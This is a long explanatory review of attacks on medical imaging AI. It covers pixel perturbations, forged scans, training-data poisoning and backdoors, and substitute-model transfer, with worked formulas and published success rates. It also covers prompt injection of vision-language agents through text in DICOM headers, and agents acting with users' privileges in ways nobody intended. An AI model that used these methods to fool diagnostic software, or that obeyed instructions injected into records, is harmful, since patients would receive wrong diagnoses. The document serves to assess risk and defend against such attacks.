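# Attacks on Medical Imaging AI: How Mature They Are and When They Would Become an Imminent Threat

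## How scan-reading AI works in a hospital and where it can be manipulated

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other medical images. It may estimate the probability of disease, outline a suspicious spot, or move a scan up the queue for a radiologist, the doctor who specialises in reading scans. Most current products use neural networks, which are programs trained on large collections of scans with known findings.

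An attack on such software is a deliberate attempt to make it give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how easily image-recognition networks in general make mistakes when an image is changed too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) showed the same weakness in medical-imaging models. Researchers have since fooled test models many times. It is much less certain whether anyone could do this in a working hospital, and what would happen to patients if they did.

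### The path of one chest X-ray

When a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, a doctor may suspect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A technologist takes a chest X-ray, and the machine saves it as a DICOM file. DICOM is the standard format for medical images and the standard protocol for sending them over a network. The file holds the image's pixels and text such as the patient's name and the type of examination.

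*Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens next at a hospital with a fairly modern set-up. The file goes to a router, which forwards copies to PACS (the system that stores medical images and sends them to readers) and to a second archive that other departments can open from the patient's record. Once an AI product is in routine use, the router also sends a copy directly to it. The AI software writes its result back into PACS as a separate object, such as marks to lay over the image, and can flag the scan in the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist reads the scan and writes a report, and the treating doctor acts on that report, in this case perhaps by putting a tube into the chest.

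Hospitals set this up in different ways. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the University of Pennsylvania in which PACS sent abdominal CT scans over a private connection to a rented cloud server, where AI measured the liver and spleen. The measurements appeared in the radiologist's report when the radiologist opened a template. The round trip took 2.8 minutes on average. Over 60 days the server analysed 991 scans, but network errors prevented the results of 207 from being returned.

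*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) describes a different arrangement at a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. A commercial AI product returned its reading of a chest X-ray in a median of 4 minutes, and emergency physicians saw the result in their image viewer. The radiologists who wrote the CT reports worked on a separate system, so they did not see it.

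What an attacker could achieve depends on where they alter the X-ray. If they alter it at the scanner or before it reaches the router, both the AI and the radiologist receive the altered image. In the arrangement that Dikici and colleagues describe, the two copies take separate paths after the router. Altering the X-ray on the AI's path leaves the radiologist's copy unchanged, so the radiologist has a chance to notice that the AI's answer does not fit the image. In the Pennsylvania arrangement, the AI gets its copy from PACS, so a change made inside PACS before that transfer reaches both readers.

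The AI's result is also exposed on its way back, and an intruder who can rewrite it does not need to fool the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks that exploit how a model learns and computes from attacks on the platform it runs on, and treats the latter as ordinary cybersecurity.

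Attackers could also target the data used to retrain the model. Dikici and colleagues propose a feedback stage in which radiologists correct the AI's marks, a database stores the corrections, and a training server periodically uses them to produce an updated model. They simulated this with software that detects brain tumours in MRI scans. As the training set grew from 93 to 217 scans, false alarms fell from 14.2 to 9.12 per patient. This improvement is a good reason for a hospital to want such a loop, but it also shows that 124 additional scans were enough to change the model's behaviour noticeably. Anyone who can write to the database of corrections has some influence over what the next version learns.

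### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. CheXNet, an early and much-copied research model by Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through a network of 121 layers. Each layer combines numbers from earlier layers, giving some more weight than others, and training sets those weights. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the model on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, which software had labeled by searching radiologists' written reports for disease names.

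The last layer produces one number, the score $z$, which can be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. A fixed formula called the sigmoid squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

Read backwards, $z$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, or "log-odds" for short. A probability of 0.50 is a score of zero.

Someone has to choose the threshold that turns a probability into a label, and makers choose differently. The Mardin product scored each of eight findings from 1 to 100 and called anything above 50 positive. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* describes another product, from Lunit, with a cut-off of 15%, a level at which it had caught 95% of abnormal cases in earlier tests. Researchers can also change the threshold to suit their purposes. *Performance of AI to exclude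 normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* used a later Lunit version to identify normal scans and evaluated it at two thresholds, so the same X-ray with the same score could count as normal at one and not at the other.

Because of the threshold, Damar and Yaman also could not retrieve scores of 50 or below, so they could not tell a scan that scored 49 from one that scored 2. An attacker who wants to hide a disease only needs to lower the score to 50 or below.

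### Four kinds of manipulation

The manipulation researchers have studied most is the perturbation, a change to the pixels that is usually too small for a person to see. An altered image that makes the model give a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. The security literature calls this kind of attack evasion, and 43.8% of the studies in a survey by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, dealt with it. A perturbation targets only the software, so a radiologist can still see the collapsed lung on an altered X-ray.

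A forged scan is meant to fool people as well as AI. An attacker adds a disease to a real scan, removes one from it, or uses AI to generate an entire scan. For example, Jekyll, a system cited by Chang and colleagues, alters a person's chest X-ray or retinal photograph so that it appears to show a disease the attacker has chosen. A radiologist who checks the AI's result against the forged scan finds that the two agree.

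Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes training scans, or their labels, so that the finished model makes errors the attacker has chosen. In one variety, called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a scan contains a trigger, such as a small mark, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the scans the model later receives.

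Prompt injection is the newest of the four. It works on vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. These models follow written instructions, and they can mistake words in the accompanying record or in the image itself for instructions from their user. A plain classifier such as CheXNet is immune because it takes no instructions and only turns pixels into numbers.

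### What the attacker knows

Any claim about one of these attacks depends on its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the model's learned weights. (Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the design.) In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Intermediate cases are called grey-box attacks. For example, an attacker may know which stock design a product uses but have none of its weights.

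White-box tests assume a very well-informed attacker and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, are mainly meant to show how a system performs in the worst case. A high success rate in such a test therefore shows that the model is weak, but it is a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical because they need no inside knowledge. Some rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another.

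Chang and colleagues review the potential attackers in healthcare, whose access to the AI does not always match their knowledge of it. A doctor or nurse can typically feed scans to the AI and see its answers but knows nothing about how it works internally. A company that hosts the model knows everything about it. Patients generally have no access to the software, though they increasingly supply images themselves through telemedicine. Outside criminals start with neither knowledge nor access and have to break in.

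### Why many tiny changes add up

The perturbation attack has a precise mathematical form. Let $x$ be the X-ray, written as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability of disease and $t$ the threshold. The model rightly flags the scan, so $f(x) \ge t$. An attacker who wants to hide the disease looks for a change $d$ such that

$$f(x+d) < t \quad \text{while} \quad |d_i| \le e \ \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

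To plant a false finding, the attacker starts with a scan that the model scores below the threshold and looks for a change that raises the score above it. The limit $e$ on the size of the change only approximates "too small to see", because whether a radiologist notices a change also depends on where it falls in the image and what pattern it makes.

Now suppose that the model is as simple as possible. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

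$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Changing one pixel by $e$ moves the score by $e$ times that pixel's weight, which is very little. But an attacker can change every pixel by $e$, each in whichever direction lowers the score, so the changes add up. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al.) gives the total change as $e \times m \times n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and $n$ is the number of pixels.

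Put in some numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $n$ = 50,176. Let the average weight be 0.001, and let $e$ be 4/255, or four of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image. The shift is

$$\frac{4}{255} \times 0.001 \times 50{,}176 \approx 0.79$$

in log-odds. A scan with a disease probability of 0.60 has log-odds of about 0.41. Take away 0.79 and the log-odds are −0.38, which is a probability of about 0.41. With the threshold at 0.50, the label flips from "disease" to "no disease". (This is the most that the change can do. Pixels that are already fully black or white have no room to move one way, so a real picture would shift a little less.)

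Random noise of the same strength barely changes the model's output. If each pixel independently moves up or down by four steps at random, most of the contributions cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is 0.0035, or 1/224 of the shift from the deliberate perturbation, and the probability stays at 0.60 to two decimal places. A model that tolerates noise from a grainy detector can therefore still be vulnerable to a deliberate perturbation no stronger than that noise.

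The cut-off matters here as much as the shift. At a cut-off of 15%, an attack that lowers a scan's score from 60% to 41% fails because the scan is still positive. To get the score below 15%, the attacker would need a shift of 2.14, nearly three times as large. But a low cut-off also makes false alarms easier to cause. A shift of 0.79 is enough to raise a healthy scan from 7.5% to 15%, whereas at a cut-off of 50% the scan would have to start at about 31%. Tuning a product to miss very little therefore makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real finding but easier to cause a false alarm, at least if the product's scores behave like the probabilities in this toy model.

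The effect is large in truly linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under worst-case changes to each pixel of up to a quarter of the brightness range. But the effect is not universal, even among linear models. The formula assumes that the average weight stays the same as pixels are added, which is not guaranteed. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable.

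Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far this explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found that the networks behaved in markedly non-linear ways even very close to a given picture, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Another explanation, among several, is that networks pick up faint patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to a person. The toy calculation shows why many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not how large a change a particular hospital's software would withstand.

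### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Medical AI can be hacked" may mean that a model can be fooled, that a hospital can be attacked, or that a patient would be harmed. People often offer evidence for one of these as if it settled the others. It helps to write the risk from a tampered image as a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{image altered}) \times P(\text{model fooled, if altered}) \times P(\text{patient harmed, if fooled})$$

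A laboratory experiment measures the middle term. Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer, by adapting the same off-the-shelf network to public image collections. Both white-box and black-box attacks on them were highly successful. Even a 100% success rate would only set the middle term to 1 and leave the other two unchanged.

Whether a hospital can be attacked depends on its networks, passwords and staff. Chang and colleagues report that criminals exploit known weaknesses in PACS and in outdated operating systems to plant ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. These break-ins can stop an AI product from working and show that outsiders do get into hospital systems, but they are not evidence that anyone has altered a scan once inside.

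The harm from a wrong AI answer depends on what people do with it. In the Mardin study, the AI found 90.8% of 65 collapsed lungs confirmed by CT, while a single emergency physician reading the X-rays without the AI's help found 50.8%. Only the AI caught the collapsed lung in 31 patients (47.7%). If someone had suppressed the AI's findings in those cases, this physician would still have missed them on the X-rays. But the physician didn't have the patients' histories, examinations or blood tests, which a doctor at the bedside would have had. All 31 patients also had a CT scan within four hours, which showed the collapsed lung anyway.

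## Three views of how close the threat is

Researchers on all sides agree that small changes to an image can fool a model, but they disagree about how likely anyone is to alter a real scan and how likely a resulting error is to harm a patient. Some think the threat is already practical. Others think it is still a laboratory finding because criminals have easier ways to get what they want. A third group says the danger depends on how hospitals use the software, and grows as the software starts to act without human review.

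### The threat is already practical

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued for this view in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (*Science*, 2019). Researchers have found adversarial examples for essentially every type of machine-learning model they have tried, so a hospital cannot avoid the problem by buying a different type. The known defences make models less accurate, and a defender has to stop every possible attack because an attacker needs only one that works. Hospital computer systems are notoriously difficult to update, so even a good defence would be hard to roll out.

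Their next premise, which is specific to medicine, is that often nobody can say for certain what the right answer is, for example whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous. Someone who tampers only with borderline cases can keep pushing the results in one direction, because a reviewer who disagrees with the software can't easily show that it was wrong.

Billing already gives clinics a financial reason to influence the images an insurer's software receives. Clinics take their own pictures, so they do not have to break into a computer system. They may not even have to alter the image file. Finlayson and colleagues cite experiments in which rotating an image to a particular angle was enough to fool a modern network, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle.

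They concluded that health care is "a plausible ground zero" for adversarial examples in real-world practice, which is a weaker claim than "already practical". They conceded that sophisticated attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context", and they left open whether to act early or wait. Acting early might make hospitals safer, but it might also tie them to rules built around the wrong threat model. They thought that keeping vulnerable software out of hospitals until it was secure could do more harm than good. They believed that the motive and the weakness already existed and that attacks might follow.

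Mirsky and colleagues extended the concern to forged CT scans in the same year. By March 2026 it was on the programme of the European Congress of Radiology, where Renato Cuocolo predicted a new form of ransomware, according to MedicalExpo's trade-magazine report *Do No Harm* (2026). Criminals would slip a few corrupted or synthetic images into a hospital's archive, rather than lock its files, and charge the hospital to find out which images it could trust.

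This scenario is stronger than most because the criminals would not need to fool a particular model or choose a particular patient. A few proven forgeries would cast doubt on the whole archive. But Cuocolo was describing a possibility, and the magazine's report mentions no hospital where it has happened. Another speaker, Brendan Kelly, advised hospitals to assume that intruders will get in and to limit the damage they can do, which is sensible whether or not the intruders are interested in scans.

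### It is still a laboratory finding

The sceptics' slogan comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient shows an attacker which way to change each pixel's value and how much each change will matter. (In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights.) The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

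The main premise is that attackers, for economic reasons, use whichever method takes the fewest resources. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what real attackers do. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks that still work.

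A 2021 contest supports the same conclusion. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods, and a spammer has to get past all of them.

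Researchers rarely count the money and effort an attack would take, though both would matter to a criminal. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

None of this means that working AI systems are safe, because the phishing tricks evaded a real detector without any mathematics. At the end of their conference talk, the researchers returned to the slogan, asked whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

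Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), turned the economic premise into a formula. They asked when it pays to build a robust model, meaning one that resists adversarial examples but makes more ordinary mistakes. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of all predictions that are attacks. Let an ordinary error cost $c_n$ and an error caused by an attack cost $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that none succeeds against the robust one. Leaving out the cost of training, their equation for the break-even point comes to

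$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{c_n}{c_a} \times \frac{z}{A-z}$$

When both kinds of error are equally serious, this reduces to $z = pA$. In the paper's example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions involve attacks, so a robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

As an example of this, a hospital might read 100,000 scans a year with a model that is 95% accurate and would lose one percentage point of accuracy if made robust. If an attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is better only when someone tampers with more than about 1,050 scans a year. If an attack does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 11. Including the computing needed for training raises the threshold again, since robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much.

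So the case against robust models is strong if attacks are rare, but the formula cannot show that they are, because Raff and colleagues filled in the likelihood of each type of attack from their own judgement. They set it near zero for white-box attacks, reasoning that anyone who knows that much about a company's systems has easier ways to do damage. Although some people cite them as sceptics, they classed black-box and grey-box evasion as "realistic".

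Raff and colleagues also examined eight allegedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. To count as real, an attack had to happen outside academia, with malicious intent, against an organisation that did not want it. Most did not meet these criteria. Outsiders got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance and messages past a Proofpoint spam filter, but both companies learned of the flaws through disclosure, and Raff and colleagues had no confirmation that criminals had used them. Academics designed a printed patch that, when worn on a hat, stops a face-recognition system from recognising the wearer, but the patch might only draw attention to someone trying to hide.

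One of the eight cases was plainly a crime. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imagery) to pass a government tax office's face check, and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues give this case less weight because fingerprints or in-person registration could have largely prevented it. That is a good point about prevention, but the theft still happened. The attack also resembles a forged scan much more than a perturbation.

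None of the eight cases involved a hospital, but Raff and colleagues briefly discuss medicine. They argue that anyone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis would find it far easier to edit the medical record than to alter a scan undetected. They also note that criminals who attack hospitals mainly use ransomware, because an adversarial attack currently takes a lot of effort and offers them little benefit. They expect this to change, because adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option left if companies improve only their ordinary security.

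The third piece of evidence is a survey of 271 people who work with AI about what an outsider could access in their systems, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). An outsider could both submit inputs and access the model itself, which a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1% of cases. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

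The research often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice. Eight of the eleven black-box methods that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of survey respondents allowed that many. Another 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Similarly, 13 of 16 data poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, whereas 71.6% of respondents said outsiders could not access theirs. However, 48.1% adapted models obtained from someone else, and an attacker could already have planted a backdoor in one of those.

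Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker", but also that the conditions for all six kinds of attack they examined exist somewhere in practice.

### How far this carries over to medicine

None of these three works is mainly about medicine. Their evidence applies to medical attacks less well than the economic premise, which applies easily because a criminal who breaks into a hospital has the same reasons to save effort as one who sends spam.

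The lack of known cases in hospitals is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than the lack of known cases in phishing. A phisher has to publish the fake page, and security companies collect such pages by the thousand, so somebody would probably have noticed if gradient attacks were common there. But an altered scan that misleads an AI product looks like one of the product's ordinary mistakes, so unless someone compares the file with the original, there may be nothing to report to an incident database.

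Some of the obstacles to attacking medical imaging AI also differ from those in network security. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both draw on Apruzzese and colleagues in discussing software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The 2026 paper calls gradient attacks impractical there because attackers cannot see inside the model, outsiders are not supposed to query it, and the features it examines constrain one another. The first two obstacles also exist for an AI product inside a hospital, but the third mostly does not, because almost any pixel in an X-ray can be made slightly lighter or darker and the file will still open, while malicious network traffic has to keep working after the attacker changes it.

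The survey is least informative about hospitals. Only 15.5% of respondents worked for healthcare companies, and Grosse and colleagues did not study how access varies with the application. They also counted only what outsiders could reach, so the 34.6% excludes doctors who can feed scans to the software and clinics that send images to an insurer.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that simple tricks beat real detectors. This is evidence against attackers using elaborate perturbations, but it gives no reason to think they will leave medical images alone, since rotating a photograph is also a simple trick. Similarly, the argument that editing the record is easier holds when the goal is to change what a doctor believes, but not when an insurer demands the image itself as proof.

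### It depends on how hospitals use the software

The argument from deployment concerns the last term of the product, the chance that a wrong answer harms a patient. That chance can rise even if attackers learn nothing new. Suppose a radiologist who reads the same scan catches nine in ten of the AI's wrong answers. If the hospital then lets the software act alone, each successful attack becomes ten times as likely to harm a patient.

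Speakers at the 2026 congress made parts of this argument, though in MedicalExpo's account none of them stated it as a general rule. Kelly's main concern was agentic AI, software that takes in data, makes decisions and acts within the hospital's systems. He singled out the text in a DICOM file's header, which an agent may read, as an opening for prompt injection. He proposed that when an agent reads something from a less trusted source, "its permissions should drop to the level of the author of that information." For instance, a triage tool should not keep high-level access to the hospital's image archive while it reads data from a family doctor's database.

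Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli warned that such agents act with their user's privileges. One with access to scheduling or reporting could do things nobody intended. Cuocolo described humans as the last safeguard and blind trust in AI output as itself a vulnerability. A hospital can keep a radiologist in the room and still lose that safeguard if the radiologist stops looking closely.

When Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019, some software was already making decisions without a doctor. US regulators had approved the first autonomous diagnostic system in 2018, and insurers were using machine learning to process claims.

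The sceptics' premise that attackers choose the easiest route strengthens this argument, because typing a sentence into a text field is much easier than calculating a perturbation. Software that can act on written instructions may give criminals the easy route they have lacked so far. An agent that controls more is also a more rewarding target, so greater autonomy could raise both the chance of an attack and the harm it does.

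The argument has two weak points. The speakers' example of an agent that attackers had exploited was OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI assistant, not a radiology product. The argument also assumes that a human check works. Such a check should often work against a perturbation, but it may achieve very little against a forged scan.

### Where the views part

Six questions of fact separate these positions.

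- **How much must an attacker know about the model?** If an attack needs the model's weights, very few people could carry one out. If adversarial examples transfer well to commercial products, the 4.1% figure hardly matters.
- **Can an attacker reach the images?** Sceptics can grant that intruders get into hospital networks and still doubt that they would bother with scans. Insiders are a harder case for them, because insiders have no break-in to pay for.
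- **Do altered scans mislead radiologists too?** The argument from deployment treats the radiologist as protection. If forged scans regularly deceive radiologists, hospitals that use AI cautiously are also at risk.
- **How much care already depends on the AI's output?** A product that only reorders a reading list exposes patients to delay. One that reports scans by itself exposes them to a missed diagnosis.
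- **Who would gain?** Nobody has to explain why criminals use ransomware. For altered scans, someone has to name a person who would profit more from this than from the alternatives, and then explain whether the lack of known cases means that nobody has tried or that nobody has noticed.
- **Can hospitals detect or block manipulated images, and at what price?** There is more agreement here than the rest of the debate suggests. Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, and Raff and colleagues recommended cryptographic signatures for training data. Neither measure makes the model any less accurate, so a hospital could justify the expense at a much lower rate of attack than a robust model would need.

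## Can an attack succeed without inside knowledge of the model?

An attacker who has a model's weights can usually fool it, but a survey by Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders rarely have access to them. Without the weights, an attacker has to learn about the model by querying it, or prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. How well it transfers depends mostly on how much the two models have in common.

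### How gradients guide an attack

Let $g_i$ be the gradient's entry for pixel $i$, the rate at which the model's score $z$ rises as that pixel gets brighter. A small change $d$ then moves the score by about

$$\Delta z \approx g_1d_1 + g_2d_2 + \dots + g_nd_n$$

The formula is exact for a linear model. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a white-box attacker typically makes a small change, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, keeping each pixel's total change within the limit.

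Anyone who has the weights can find out how each pixel affects the model's error with little computation, because training relies on the same calculation. Training software works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. One backward pass gives the effect of all 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. An attacker who could only submit images and read the scores would need more than 50,000 submissions to get the same list by testing one pixel at a time. Cleverer methods need far fewer, but most of those that Grosse and colleagues compared still needed between 100 and 1,000.

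### Why a substitute can work

An attacker who has no weights and can't submit anything can still train a substitute, calculate the perturbation on that, and apply it to scans meant for the real model (the target). The toy linear model from earlier shows when this works. Suppose that all weights are equally large, and that the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share $a$ of the pixels. The attacker pushes those pixels the right way and all the others the wrong way, so the target's score moves by

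$$e \times m \times n \times (2a-1)$$

If the signs agree on every pixel, the score falls by the 0.79 calculated earlier, which lowered the scan's disease probability from 0.60 to 0.41. If they agree on half the pixels, as they would by chance, the score doesn't change. To lower the probability to a threshold of 0.50, the attacker needs agreement on about 76% of the pixels. With 60% agreement, the probability falls only to 0.56, and flipping the label would require changes 2.6 times as large, which a radiologist is more likely to notice.

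*Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) attributes the transfer of attacks between separately trained networks to similar decision boundaries, the sets of images at which each model's label flips. The paper cites earlier experiments in which the boundaries of different networks were closer to each other, on average, than to the images. A perturbation that moves an image across one network's boundary will therefore often move it across another's.

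### When the substitute is nearly a copy

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues tested transfer on their classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs. For the black-box test, the researchers trained another model of the same design and made the adversarial examples against it. The table gives the share of images the target model classified correctly.

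| Images | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box perturbation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box perturbation | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Black-box patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch, for comparison | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The patches are conspicuous patterns that cover part of the image. The same pattern works on any image, so the attacker doesn't need the image file in advance. The ordinary patches came from real medical images that the model had classified with the most confidence, and they did much less damage.

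Accuracy depends on where the threshold is, so researchers also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUROC near 0 means the model ranks almost every healthy scan above almost every diseased one, which is unlikely without a deliberate attack. The black-box perturbations reduced the AUROC for chest X-rays from 0.937 to 0.014.

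The attacker in this test lacked little except the target model's weights. The substitute had the same design as the target, and Bortsova and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies, including this one, also trained both models on the same data. Finlayson and colleagues justified the shared design by arguing that nearly all the most successful published models in medical imaging adapted one of a few stock networks, and that makers would probably have to disclose their designs to get through peer review and approval. The test is a reasonable guide to products built from a stock network and public images, but it probably overstates how easy the attack would be against a product with a private design and private data.

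### What weakens transfer

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much each of these advantages helps an attacker. They used 88,702 eye photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, and two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They split the training images into two halves with no patients in common, and trained the substitute on either the same half as the target or the other one. The attacker could not query the target. The table gives the target's AUROC for models trained from scratch, averaged over both designs and two standard attack methods.

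| Substitute, compared with the target | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same design, half as many other images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
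| Different design, half as many other images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On chest X-rays, an attacker who knew the model's design and training images could reduce its performance to chance, while one who knew neither and had half as many images only lowered it from 0.75 to 0.69. For X-rays and tissue images, using a different design weakened the attack more than using different images. For eye photographs, the two mattered about equally.

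Pretraining can undo much of this protection. Developers often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, because this saves time and can improve accuracy. When the target and the substitute were both pretrained, the AUROC for chest X-rays fell from 0.78 to 0.31 if they shared a design and to 0.50 if they didn't. For eye photographs, it fell from 0.94 to 0.00 with a shared design and to 0.24 without one. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks resemble each other more because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. The results for tissue images fit this explanation, since pretraining did not improve accuracy there and made attacks transfer less well.

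An attacker needs no inside information to guess that a product's model was pretrained on ImageNet. Companies often adapt other people's models, and an attacker can download the original if it is public.

The test closest to a realistic attack in this study combined all of these conditions. The target was trained on a small set (about 4,000 eye photographs or X-rays, or about 15,000 tissue images), the substitute had a different design and was trained on other patients, and both were pretrained on ImageNet. With the same knowledge in each case, the attacker lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.45 for eye photographs, but only from 0.69 to 0.62 for chest X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.75 for tissue images. Small models trained from scratch were barely affected, but few hospitals would want the ones for eye photographs and X-rays, which had AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.64 before the attack.

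These figures also depend on the strength of the perturbation. Bortsova and colleagues chose the strongest one that still looked subtle to them, and it was already faintly visible on X-rays. When they shuffled the perturbation's pixels at random, the AUROC for X-rays stayed at 0.75, which confirms that the pattern caused the drop in performance. Tripling the strength lowered the AUROC further, from about 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.52, but made the change easier to see. In earlier white-box studies, much smaller changes had been enough. Bortsova and colleagues concluded that without inside access, medical systems "may not be very easy to attack". They had not run a blinded test of what medical experts can see, but they wanted one done.

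Attacks could transfer less well to a real product than they did in the study, because even the "other images" came from the same public collection, with the same labelling. A company's private scans would probably differ more. But the study used two standard methods, and a determined attacker might find better ones.

An AUROC also measures the model's performance when every scan in the test set has been altered, whereas an attacker with a single scan needs that scan to cross the decision threshold. Even a weak attack will change the model's result for some scans that were already close to the threshold, but the attacker can't tell which ones without querying the model. A clinic that sends an insurer hundreds of images could profit from an attack that works one time in five, but someone who wants to change one patient's result has only one attempt and can't test it first.

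### How much depends on the test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) at the University of Luxembourg doubted that such experiments support general claims. They reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on chest X-rays. Each used only one dataset, and only five papers went beyond white-box attacks.

They then attacked six networks of the same design, five each trained on a different collection of X-rays and one trained on a mixture of three collections. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so they checked how many of each model's top-ranked findings matched the reference labels. By the top finding alone, the model trained on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was the most robust, with about 15% still correct under attack, compared with less than 2% for the model trained on another collection,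 CheXpert. When they counted the top three findings, the NIH model dropped to fourth place or lower and the model trained on the mixture did best, averaging 35.6%.

Changing the test images or the attacker's goal changed the results again. On X-rays from PadChest, a third collection, the model trained on PadChest kept 53.6% of its top three findings, while the NIH model kept 13.9%. When the attacker aimed for diseases that rarely occur together with the real one, the NIH model's score for the top finding fell from 13.8% to 2.7%. Two correctly run tests can therefore give different answers about which model is safer.

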